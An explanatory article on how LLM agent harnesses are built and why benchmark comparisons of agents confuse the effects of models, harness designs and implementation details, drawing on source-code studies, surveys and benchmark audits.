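# Why LLM agents are hard to compare: unsettled engineering practice and its effect on evaluation

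## What is an LLM agent, and what is being compared when two agents are compared?

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Prominent examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which read, edit and test software. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent therefore consists of a model and a harness (called a "scaffold" in many papers), which is the conventional software around the model that does these things.

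Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for scoring an attempt. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved. But developers have no agreed way to build a harness, so two agents with different pass rates may differ in their models, the ideas behind their harnesses, and many smaller engineering choices all at once. That makes it hard to tell which difference produced the better score.

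Definitions of "agent" vary. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reviewed existing definitions and adopted a spectrum, on which a system is more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* instead separates workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the model calls, from agents, in which the model directs the process. Systems that count as agents under either definition usually run in a loop.

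### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, notes on the working environment such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. A tool request names the tool and supplies its arguments, for instance the shell tool with a command that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. Each call to the model is one step. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool. Many harnesses also have a stopping rule that does not depend on the model, such as a maximum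 number of steps.

The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history with each one, and the prompt grows with every tool output. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) in one call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A harness therefore needs rules for what to include in each prompt and how to shorten a long history. These rules are its context management. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Any detail left out of that list is no longer available to the model unless the model looks it up again.

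### A bug fix in five steps

Suppose an online shop's code contains a Python function, `final_price`, which takes a price and a discount. An employee reports that the function returns nothing when the discount is zero. The line `if discount:` causes the bug, because Python treats zero as false and skips the calculation. An agent receives the report and access to the code. Its attempt might go as follows.

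| Step | What the model decides | What the harness decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To search the code for `final_price` | How the instructions read, which tools exist, and that a search returns at most 50 matches |
| 2 | To open `pricing.py`, one of the two files that the search found | To return the first 200 lines of the file, with line numbers |
| 3 | To replace `if discount:` with `if discount is not None:` | To make the edit only if the old text occurs exactly once, and otherwise to return an error message |
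| 4 | To run the shop's tests | To stop any command after 60 seconds and to return the last 100 lines of output |
| 5 | To finish, with a short description of the fix | To accept that message as the end of the attempt and to submit the changed files |

A "decision" of the harness is a rule that a developer wrote before the task came up, and changing one can change the outcome while the model stays the same. If the fault were on line 240 of the file, the 200-line limit would hide it at step 2, and the model would have to request the rest of the file or guess. If the harness allowed only four steps, the attempt would end before the final message. The file would already be repaired by then, so the agent would pass the task if the harness submitted the files as they stood, but fail if it submitted only finished work.

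Rules just as small affect how well real harnesses work. While building an agent for a coding benchmark, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that start from the current folder) after the agent moved out of the project's main folder. They changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

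One might briefly describe the shop agent as searching, editing and then testing. That is its agent design, the idea of how an agent should work. Line limits, path rules and time limits are implementation details, the choices that a description of the design leaves open but somebody has to make before the design can run.

### The three jobs of a harness

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a formal definition. A harness *h* consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. Given a model *m* and a task *x*, it starts from the task's initial state and repeats three operations at each step *t*:

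```
context:   c_t           =  C(s_t)
action:    a_t           ~  m( · | c_t)
update:    o_t, s_(t+1)  ~  U( · | s_t, a_t ; x)
```

The state *s* holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. *C* selects what goes into the model's context: the instructions, the tool descriptions and part of the history. The model responds with an action *a*. The sign ~ means that the action is sampled, so the same context can lead to different actions. *U* carries out the action, collects the observation *o* and updates the state. It also checks the output and makes any extra model calls, for example to summarise old history. *T* determines when the attempt ends. A scoring rule then turns the record of the attempt into a number between 0 and 1. In the shop example, the wording of the instructions belongs to *C*, the exact-match rule belongs to *U*, and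 accepting the final message belongs to *T*.

The model appears in only one of the three lines, where its only input is the context that *C* has built. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation in terms of control theory and concludes that recovery from errors is a property of the harness, not the model. The formula does not fully support that conclusion, because when an edit fails at step 3, the harness determines whether an error message comes back and how clear it is, but the model still has to write a better edit.

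*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the harness more finely, into six parts: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. It also notes that some harnesses contain several models and must choose which one acts at each step, in which case "the model" in a comparison is itself a collection. The term "harness" can also be confusing because benchmarks have their own supporting software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an evaluation harness. This software runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The word "harness" alone normally means the software that lets the model act.

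### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence about agents comes from six benchmarks.

- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, with short test programs that check each answer.
- *WebArena* (2023) provides self-contained imitations of websites such as shops and forums, on which agents carry out 812 tasks, by the count in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026).
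- GAIA is a set of 466 questions that call for reasoning, web browsing and tool use; Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, reported that people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real issue reports in 12 Python projects, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an agent must change the code so that tests it never sees will pass.
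- SWE-bench Pro, by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 longer problems from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, has 89 hand-made command-line tasks, such as compiling code or training a model.

Several of these benchmarks have become less useful for comparing leading models. Guo and colleagues count HumanEval among the tests on which such models now score near the top. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. It also found signs that every leading model it checked had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew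 that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks would distort a comparison even if every agent used the same harness, so they add to the problem of separating the model's effect from the harness's.

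### Three questions and one score

People use benchmark scores to answer at least three questions: which model is better, which agent design is better, and which finished system a user should choose. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the first question from the third. They treat model evaluation as a scientific question for researchers and advise leaving prices out of it, because prices fall over time and some companies can run models more cheaply than others. Choosing a system is a practical question, for which the buyer also needs to know the price. The second question arises whenever a paper proposes a design idea, such as planning first or reviewing one's own output, and offers a higher score as evidence for it.

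The answers can conflict, as the following example with two models, A and B, and two harnesses shows. The plain harness runs the basic loop. The review harness is the same except that the model must check its own work before it finishes. The pass rates below are invented and leave out the chance variation that real scores show between repeated runs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 52% | 46% |
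| Review harness | 50% | 58% |

A researcher who compares the models in the plain harness finds that A's pass rate is 6 percentage points higher than B's. In the review harness, B's would have been 8 points higher than A's. A designer who tests self-review with model A finds that it lowers the pass rate by 2 points, but with model B the designer would have found a gain of 12. The researcher may therefore report that A is the better model, and the designer that the plain harness is the better design. However, B in the review harness has the highest pass rate, and neither report would lead a user to choose it.

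The difficulty remains after averaging. Model B leads model A by 1 point on average across both harnesses, and the review harness leads the plain one by 5 points on average across both models. Adding half of each lead to the overall mean of 51.5% predicts 54.5% for model B in the review harness, but the table shows 58%. Statisticians call the remaining 3.5 points the interaction, the part of a result specific to a particular pairing of model and harness. Here the interaction is larger than the average effect of either the model (0.5 points) or the harness (2.5 points).

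Readers of published results often have even less information. Suppose one company reports 52% for model A in the plain harness, another reports 58% for model B in the review harness, and nobody has run the other two combinations. Suppose also that B would score 46% in the plain harness and A would score 50% in the review harness. Switching the model first loses 6 points, and then switching the harness gains 12. Switching the harness first loses 2 points, and then switching the model gains 8. Both orders add up to the 6-point gap, but the gain comes from the harness in the first and from the model in the second.

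A comparison in which everything differs can still be useful to a buyer. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists each score with its harness, model and cost. On 165 GAIA questions, OpenAI's o4-mini at a low reasoning setting, in a harness called HAL Generalist Agent, scored 58.2% for about $73. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in a harness called Open Deep Research, scored 57.6% for about $1,686. For similar questions, the first system is a fairly clear choice over the second, but the results are little help in judging which model is better, because the harnesses differ too.

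One response is to keep the harness the same for every model. Deng and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Pro by running every model in the SWE-agent harness, with the same prompt and at most 50 steps. They had also tried a second harness, Agentless, but set it aside because it handled changes to several files poorly and produced low scores. Their ranking therefore applies to models running in SWE-agent, and it could reverse in another harness, as the invented table shows.

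Scores are rarely labelled with that qualification. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually report one number for each model on each benchmark and credit it to the model. They find that people read the same number as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress and a fact about the agent, and they consider only the last reading well defined. A benchmark's name can also stay the same while the harness changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so models tested before and after that date ran under different conditions unless the earlier ones were retested. On Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, which is too much to ignore. A score belongs to the combination of model, agent design and implementation details,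 but authors and readers often credit it to just one of them.

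## Which parts of agent building have become standard, and which have not?

By 2026, developers of coding agents had largely agreed on how the parts of an agent connect, but not on how an agent should work. The evidence is mainly from two source-code studies. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined 11 agents, mostly in their July 2026 versions. Six agents appear in both. Only *Harness Engineering* covers Claude Code, using a copy of the source code that had circulated since March 2026. Neither sample is random, so the counts below describe only these agents.

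### What most coding agents share

The most widely shared element is the basic loop of model calls and tool calls. Researchers often call this loop ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Barbaste and colleagues find some version of it in all eleven agents they examine, although these include Aider, an open-source tool whose model requests no tools. In Rombaut's sample of 13 agents, the loop is the main control structure of seven, and eleven combine two or more basic structures, for example by adding a cycle of tests and repairs.

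Structured tool calls, in which the model names a tool and supplies its arguments, are also common. Rombaut finds that every model that controls the sequence of actions can read, search, edit and execute code. In five of the 13 agents, the model can edit a file by supplying the exact old text and its replacement. But each developer chooses its tools' names, arguments and output formats.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by Anthropic in 2024, is an open specification for connecting agents to tools that run outside the harness. Suppose the online shop in the earlier example keeps its bug reports in a separate tracker. Without a common protocol, someone would have to write new code to connect the tracker to each agent. A developer can instead write one MCP server for the tracker, which is a program that lists its tools and runs them on request. Any harness that supports MCP can get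 the list, offer the tools to its model and forward the model's calls to the server.

Eight of the 11 agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP, but only five of Rombaut's 13 do. The type of agent explains much of the gap. In Rombaut's sample, four of the five tools for interactive use support MCP, compared with one of the eight agents that come mainly from benchmark research. The remaining interactive tool, Pi, omits MCP on principle, and its documentation recommends ordinary command-line programs with written instructions instead.

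Instruction files are text files in a code repository that tell an agent about the project, such as how to run its tests. AGENTS.md is a common name, but Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, looks for GEMINI.md. Eight of the eleven agents find such files automatically. Some also read their competitors' files. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, accepts AGENTS.md and the formats of two rival editors. Despite this support in the software, developers' configuration practices remained fragmented, according to a study of 2,926 GitHub repositories by Galster and colleagues that Rombaut cites.

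Skills are a newer convention. A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Nine of the eleven agents support skills, one more than support MCP. Eight of those nine first give the model only brief details about each skill, such as its name and description, and load the full instructions when needed.

Some conventions spread because one company copied another. Codex has adopted almost all of Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where outside code can inspect or block an action. OpenHands, an open-source agent, reads Claude Code's plugin format.

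Although the eleven agents share conventions, each team wrote its own loop. None runs on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, a library of ready-made components. Rombaut's sample contains an exception, the research agent Prometheus, which uses LangGraph, a library related to LangChain.

### Three agents on twelve dimensions

Rombaut began with six dimensions from earlier literature, tried them on Aider and OpenHands, and expanded the taxonomy to twelve as further differences emerged in the code. The table uses these dimensions to describe Aider, Codex, and mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal agent from the team behind SWE-agent.

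| Dimension | mini-swe-agent | Aider | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Basic loop | User starts each edit; tests and repairs run automatically | Basic loop |
| Who chooses what happens next | Model | User | Model |
| Control code | Simple loop, with exceptions as signals | Simple loop | Loop driven by events |
| Tools for the model | 1, a shell | 0 | About 20 or more |
| Editing | Shell commands | 13 text formats, chosen by model | Patch tool |
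| When the tool list is set | At the start | At the start | Before every model call |
| Finding relevant code | Model searches | Ranked map of the code | Model searches |
| Isolation of commands | Separate shell process for each | None | Operating-system sandbox |
| Stored history | Full list of messages | Summaries overwrite old messages | Full list, with a filtered view for the model |
| Shortening history | None; fails when the history is too long | Model writes summaries | Model writes summaries |
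| Use of several models | One model | Separate models for some jobs | Separate models for safety checks and memory |
| Memory between sessions | None | Settings written by the user | Notes drawn from past sessions |

In both mini-swe-agent and Codex, a model searches, edits and tests code in a loop. They differ in most of the other rows, so a brief description could make them sound more alike than they are. Aider differs from both in a more basic way, because its user selects the files. If the user selects the wrong ones, the agent may fail at a task it could otherwise have solved.

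The taxonomy has some limitations. Rombaut worked alone, with AI assistance, and later checked 296 claims against the code, confirming 267, correcting 19 and accepting ten as minor simplifications. The study does not measure performance, so it cannot show which position on a dimension is better. It also describes particular versions of software that changes quickly. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026 even mini-swe-agent had gained a time limit and a cap on consecutive malformed actions.

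### Where designs still differ

**Tools.** Aider gives its model no tools, mini-swe-agent gives it one, and Claude Code has 43. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that also serves as a personal assistant, has 69. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents, has the most, at least 109. Tools with the same purpose can also behave differently. Suppose that, in step 3 of the shop example, the model gets the spacing of the old text slightly wrong. Claude Code requires an exact match and would return an error. OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, tries up to nine increasingly lenient ways to find the text. Gemini CLI tries several and then has a model repair the request. The same mistake could add a step in one agent and go unnoticed in another. OpenCode also gives OpenAI's GPT models one editing tool and other models another, so two models compared in OpenCode may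 be using different tools.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether agents have settled on a way to shorten their history. Rombaut identifies seven strategies and considers the question open, whereas Barbaste and colleagues find that seven of their eleven agents have converged on one method, in which a model summarises the history once it passes a set length. Rombaut's sample includes more research agents, some of which limit the history in advance by capping search rounds or giving each stage its own messages. Even agents that write summaries do so at different points. With a usable limit of 200,000 tokens, Gemini CLI would summarise the history at 100,000 tokens, Pi at about 183,600 and Claude Code at about 187,000. An attempt that reached 150,000 tokens would therefore still have its full history in Pi or Claude Code, but only a summary and the most recent part in Gemini CLI.

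Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, each made by a model company, all have a planning mode in which the agent can read code but not change it. In Mistral Vibe, the agent can write only to a plan file until the user has reviewed the plan. Pi has no built-in planner. In research agents, "planning" means quite different things. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of ten stages, while Moatless Tools can explore a tree of possible actions, score the results and return to the more promising branches.

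**Memory.** Codex extracts information from past sessions in the background, and a separate agent organises it into files for later use. Gemini CLI also has an agent that proposes additions to memory, but the user must approve them. Hermes keeps two text files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, while Pi and mini-swe-agent keep no such notes. These differences matter on a benchmark if nobody clears the memory between tasks, because later attempts could benefit from earlier ones.

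Harnesses differ in whether and how they check the model's work. Aider runs code checks and tests after an edit and sends any failures back to the model, up to three times by default. If the model tries to finish after changing code without new evidence that it works, Hermes rejects the final message and continues the attempt. Pi has no comparable check, so a model that skipped the tests in step 4 of the shop example could still finish.

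Nine of the eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues can delegate work to other agents, although Pi needs an extension to do so. Mistral Vibe runs one helper agent at a time and lets it explore but not edit. Hermes runs up to three helpers at once by default, and Claude Code's helpers can start helpers of their own. In Codex, the highest reasoning setting, "ultra", also turns on automatic delegation, so a user who appears to be adjusting only how long the model reasons may also be changing the agent design.

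Agents differ in how they recover from errors, such as repeating an action that does not work. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three, but automatically rejects such requests when it runs without a user. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures, while Claude Code, Codex and Pi have no automatic detection. Some research agents also make several attempts at the same task. Agentless generates 20 candidate patches by default and chooses one by majority vote. Rombaut points out that a benchmark score does not separate the quality of one attempt from the benefit of choosing among many.

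### What surveys of practice and research found

Source code shows how agents work but reveals little about how organisations build them, and both studies mainly cover coding. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 conference talks by practitioners from several industries, selected from 234 given between September 2024 and September 2025. A language model extracted statements about architecture from the transcripts. Three other models checked its work, and the study kept a finding only if at least two of them confirmed it. Two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

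They identified eleven strategies and ten patterns, some of which lead to different designs. Some teams start with as few agents as possible and add another only when it measurably improves performance. Others create agents to match company departments such as sales and human resources, or have several agents vote on an answer. Choices also vary by field. Businesses often put their processes into fixed workflows, while interactive assistants leave more decisions to the model. Unlike the developers of the eleven agents above, the speakers mentioned many general-purpose frameworks, including AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph.

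Speakers valued common interfaces. Mature MCP tools made them more willing to add agents to an existing system than to build a new one. Su and colleagues also conclude that connecting tools, managing memory and setting up monitoring take more development time than work on the model's behaviour.

These findings are better evidence of variety than of how common each approach is, because the article does not give the number of talks behind each strategy. Conference speakers may also favour successful projects and their own products. Some transcription errors remain despite the checks, such as "Land Graph" and "Pedantic AI" in the list of frameworks, presumably LangGraph and Pydantic AI.

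The research literature is larger but further from everyday practice. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and sorted them into five stages of development: requirements, architecture, implementation, testing and maintenance. Testing had the most contributions and requirements had the fewest. Controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation was more limited. Evidence that a method worked in an experiment therefore doesn't show that developers have adopted it.

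Ge and colleagues also compared public guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain. All three recommend the same development process, which is to choose a task, build an agent for it and improve the agent through evaluation. Two teams could follow this process faithfully and still build very different agents.

Researchers divide a harness into parts in different ways. Guo and colleagues use six parts and list two other schemes from April 2026, one with six components and one with seven layers. Barbaste and colleagues use seven subsystems.

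### Why shared interfaces do not make agents comparable

An interface standard specifies how parts exchange information, such as the format of a tool request, while a design convention specifies how an agent should behave, such as when to run tests or give up. MCP is an interface standard, and Rombaut notes that it covers how messages are transported but not what a particular type of tool must do. For example, two MCP servers could both offer a tool called `search`, but one might return ten results and the other a thousand.

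Even the same MCP server can lead to different prompts in different agents. Suppose the shop's bug tracker offers 60 tools through MCP. Mistral Vibe would describe all of them to the model. Codex normally holds MCP tools back and gives the model a tool for finding them. Hermes replaces them with three general tools if the descriptions of MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the model's context. The tracker works with all three agents, but in Codex and Hermes the model may have to search for a tool that it would see immediately in Vibe.

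Agents also differ in how they load instruction files. Suppose `pricing.py` is in a subfolder with its own AGENTS.md, which says to run the tests before finishing. The user starts the agent in the main folder. Codex combines the instruction files from the project's main folder down to the current one, so it would leave out the subfolder's AGENTS.md unless the model opened it. OpenCode would add that AGENTS.md when the model read `pricing.py`. Hermes can also add instruction files from subfolders, but it blocks any that match its patterns for malicious instructions. If one agent ran the tests and another did not, the reason might be the model, the loading rule or a separate check in the harness.

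Developers sometimes agree on how agents should behave, but that agreement can be brief. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight agents. In April, Mistral Vibe's instructions told the model never to commit code (save changes to the project's version history). By July, they explained how to make a commit. The newest Codex instructions did not mention commits, while OpenCode's still prohibited them unless the user asked.

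Common interfaces make some comparisons easier. A researcher can connect two agents to the same MCP server, or run them on the same tasks with shared evaluation software such as Harbor. Interfaces can also make whole agents interchangeable. OpenHands, for example, can use Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to do its work. But replacing one with another changes the tools, the treatment of history, the checks and the instructions all at once. Two agents that match on all of Rombaut's dimensions could still differ in their prompts, because the taxonomy doesn't cover how developers write them.

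## Why have agent developers not settled on common designs?

Coding agents share a basic loop and several interfaces, but most teams that build agents for real use still write their own harness. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and 17 had written their own harness, with direct calls to the model. Two teams had started with a framework and later replaced it with their own code. Frameworks were more common in the researchers' wider survey, where 61% of developers of deployed agents used one.

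A basic harness is easy to write, so each team can design its own. Anthropic advises developers to start with direct calls to a model, because many common patterns take only a few lines of code. By contrast, few companies would write their own database, so most choose from a handful of products. The ease of writing a harness does not explain, however, why designs still differ after years of practice.

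### Models change quickly

Developers often add a rule to a harness to make up for a weakness in a model, but the next model may not have that weakness. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early near its context limit, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were useless. The resets also slowed the newer model down and sometimes wrongly discarded cached context, according to notes on a 2026 talk by Anthropic staff, which the conference organiser AI Engineer published.

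Anthropic released these two models about two months apart, in late 2025. A team that copied Anthropic's resets would soon have had a fix for a problem its model didn't have. According to the conference notes, moving a rigid harness to a new model can take weeks or months. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) therefore treats removing old parts as a regular part of the work.

New models can also break working agents. Pan and colleagues describe teams that keep an old model running alongside its replacement because their prompts, harness and tests depend on how the old one behaves.

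Developers also sometimes rebuild their agents because they find a better design, not only because new models come out. The blogger slavadubrov quotes Yichao Ji of the agent company Manus in *The harness is the car*. Ji wrote in July 2025 that his team had rebuilt its framework four times, each time because it had found a better way to manage context.

### Models respond differently to the same harness

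Even models available at the same time need different treatment. In *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, Armin Ronacher (2025), a programmer known for the web framework Flask, explains that his team chose the Vercel AI SDK, a library that offers one interface to models from several companies. The team used it only to reach the models and wrote its own loop. He would no longer use the SDK even for that limited purpose.

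One difficulty was caching. Model providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Anthropic requires developers to mark which parts to store, while other providers have their own methods. A change near the start of the prompt makes the stored copy useless, so Ronacher's team keeps its instructions and tool list almost constant and puts changing information, such as the current time, in a later message. One provider's billing rules therefore partly determine how the team arranges its prompt. Tools that run on the provider's side also caused problems. Anthropic's web search tool regularly damaged the message history when the team used it through the Vercel library, and the team had not fully worked out why.

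Ronacher concludes that the right abstraction for agents is "not yet clear" and recommends that developers use each provider's own library until it is. He is reporting one team's experience from November 2025, and he invites readers who have found a better answer to correct him.

Anthropic's engineers give a more general reason why shared tools fit poorly. In ordinary software, the choice of format for a code edit is cosmetic, because a program can convert one format to another without losing anything. But one format can be much harder than another for a model to write. For example, a common format for listing changes requires the model to state how many lines will change before it writes them. A model that often gets this number wrong would do better with another editing tool.

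Measurements on current models also show that the best harness depends on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness led consistently. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 percentage points with one Qwen model, but led mini-swe-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on a set of hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen coincided with responses that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not let the model continue.

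Some harness improvements carry over from one model to another. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortens old tool results as the context fills and reacts when the model repeats itself or stalls. With a context of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same harness also helped three other models without adjustment. A shortage of context affects every model, which may be why the harness helped all four. The result does not show that the same prompt wording or edit format would work best for every model.

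### What developers report about frameworks

A popular framework could still lead developers to common designs if it met most of their needs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, looked for the obstacles in public discussions on GitHub. They collected 1,575 agent projects and identified the ten frameworks these projects named most often, including LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. They classified developers' difficulties using 8,710 discussions. GPT-4 summarised each discussion in a sentence, and the researchers sorted the summaries by type of problem and stage of development, checking 500 by hand.

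The resulting taxonomy has four domains, divided into nine categories. The article gives different percentages for the same domains in different places, so the table shows both.

| Domain | Typical difficulties | Share in the introduction | Share in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Agents that do not stop; repeated or irrelevant messages | 25.6% for stopping problems alone | More than a third, with 21.63% for stopping problems |
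| Tools | Usage limits, permission errors, missing libraries | 14% | About 14% in one place, 25.61% in another |
| Performance | Lost history, memory errors, slow responses | 25% | 16.03% |
| Versions | Updates that do not work together | Over 23% | 23.53% in one place, over 25% in another |

Version conflicts account for roughly a quarter of the difficulties, whichever of these figures is used. When AutoGen moved from version 0.2 to 0.4, for example, its developers replaced the architecture with an incompatible one, and the community split between several packages. A framework can therefore add to the instability it should protect developers from, because they have to keep up with changes in both the model and the framework.

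Wang, Xu and colleagues then compared the ten frameworks on ease of learning, development speed, quality of abstractions, performance and ease of maintenance, using 11,910 discussions from projects built on them. No framework did well on all five. AutoGen and LangChain were good for quick prototypes but the hardest to maintain, and all ten had performance problems. About 42% of developers found that LangChain's layers of abstraction slowed them down when they needed something unusual. Among the most popular quarter of the agent projects, 96% combined two or more frameworks, so two teams that both use LangChain may have quite different systems.

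These discussions overrepresent problems, since people rarely open one to report that everything works. About half of the 11,910 discussions are about LangChain, and none come from closed-source projects. They are therefore better evidence of which problems occur than of how common those problems are.

### A prompt has no specification

Some of a harness is ordinary code that developers can test in the usual way. In the online shop, a test could call `final_price` with a price of 100 and a discount of zero, and check that the result is 100. If the function depends only on its two inputs, the test gives the same result whatever happens elsewhere in the program.

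No comparable test exists for a line in a prompt. If a developer adds "Keep your explanations short", the effect depends on the model, the other instructions and the task. The line may also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change, such as how carefully the model works through a bug.

Something similar happened to Claude Code in April 2026. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at great length, so the engineers added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the release, the engineers ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release. If a company with its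 own models and tests can miss such an effect for weeks, a small team that copies a prompt from another agent has little chance of knowing which lines help.

Prompts also leave many requirements unstated. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models handle these gaps. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

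Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as prompts included more requirements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow long instructions better. The tasks also required only a single response, not many steps. Still, the results help explain why a prompt that works well in one agent is hard to turn into a convention. Its success may depend on model behavior that the prompt does not specify and that differs in the next model.

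### Tests are too costly and noisy to remove poor choices

Poor designs could still disappear over time if developers regularly measured how well their agents worked. The best evidence that this often does not happen comes from *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested successive versions of one harness with the same model.

Among the five open-source harnesses studied, OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10 and the command-line version of OpenHands 1.5. The code editor VS Code averaged 0.8, although its developers made more changes per day than any of the five harness teams.

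In the main experiment, the researchers tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that nobody could update it during the study. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

The pass rate averaged 30.5% and varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. The rank correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.208, and chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about 23% of the time. One of the highest scores came from version 0.0.14, among the earliest tested. But token use clearly rose, from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The researchers describe this as nearly double, though the two averages give an increase of 71%. The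 initial prompt grew by about 8% and the number of steps by 18%. Because every step resends the whole history, the extra steps used especially many tokens.

Two updates show how the changes came about.

| Version | Pass rate | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.4 | 26.0% | 216,600 | 7.28 |
| 0.1.5, one day later | 26.0% | 329,900 | 10.59 |
| 0.2.3 | 26.0% | 259,000 | 9.19 |
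| 0.3.0 | 33.0% | 599,600 | 10.59 |

In version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed every automatic check. The project had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on a benchmark or set a token limit, so the developers could see that the new search tool worked but not that it made the agent 52% more expensive to run.

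The study shows that a harness can go through dozens of releases without its developers learning whether the agent is getting better. It does not prove that the development work was useless. With 50 tasks per release, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, and a stronger model might have made better use of the new features. Some of the work, such as translating the interface, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code also tended to have higher pass rates. The figures for single releases need some caution, since the article gives the pass rate of version 0.5.0 as 27% in one place and 32.5% in another.

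This is understandable because testing uses so many tokens. At 668,000 tokens per attempt, running 50 tasks twice takes about 67 million tokens. Qwen Code has ten releases a week, so its developers would need about 670 million tokens a week to test them all. Even then, they would miss many real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

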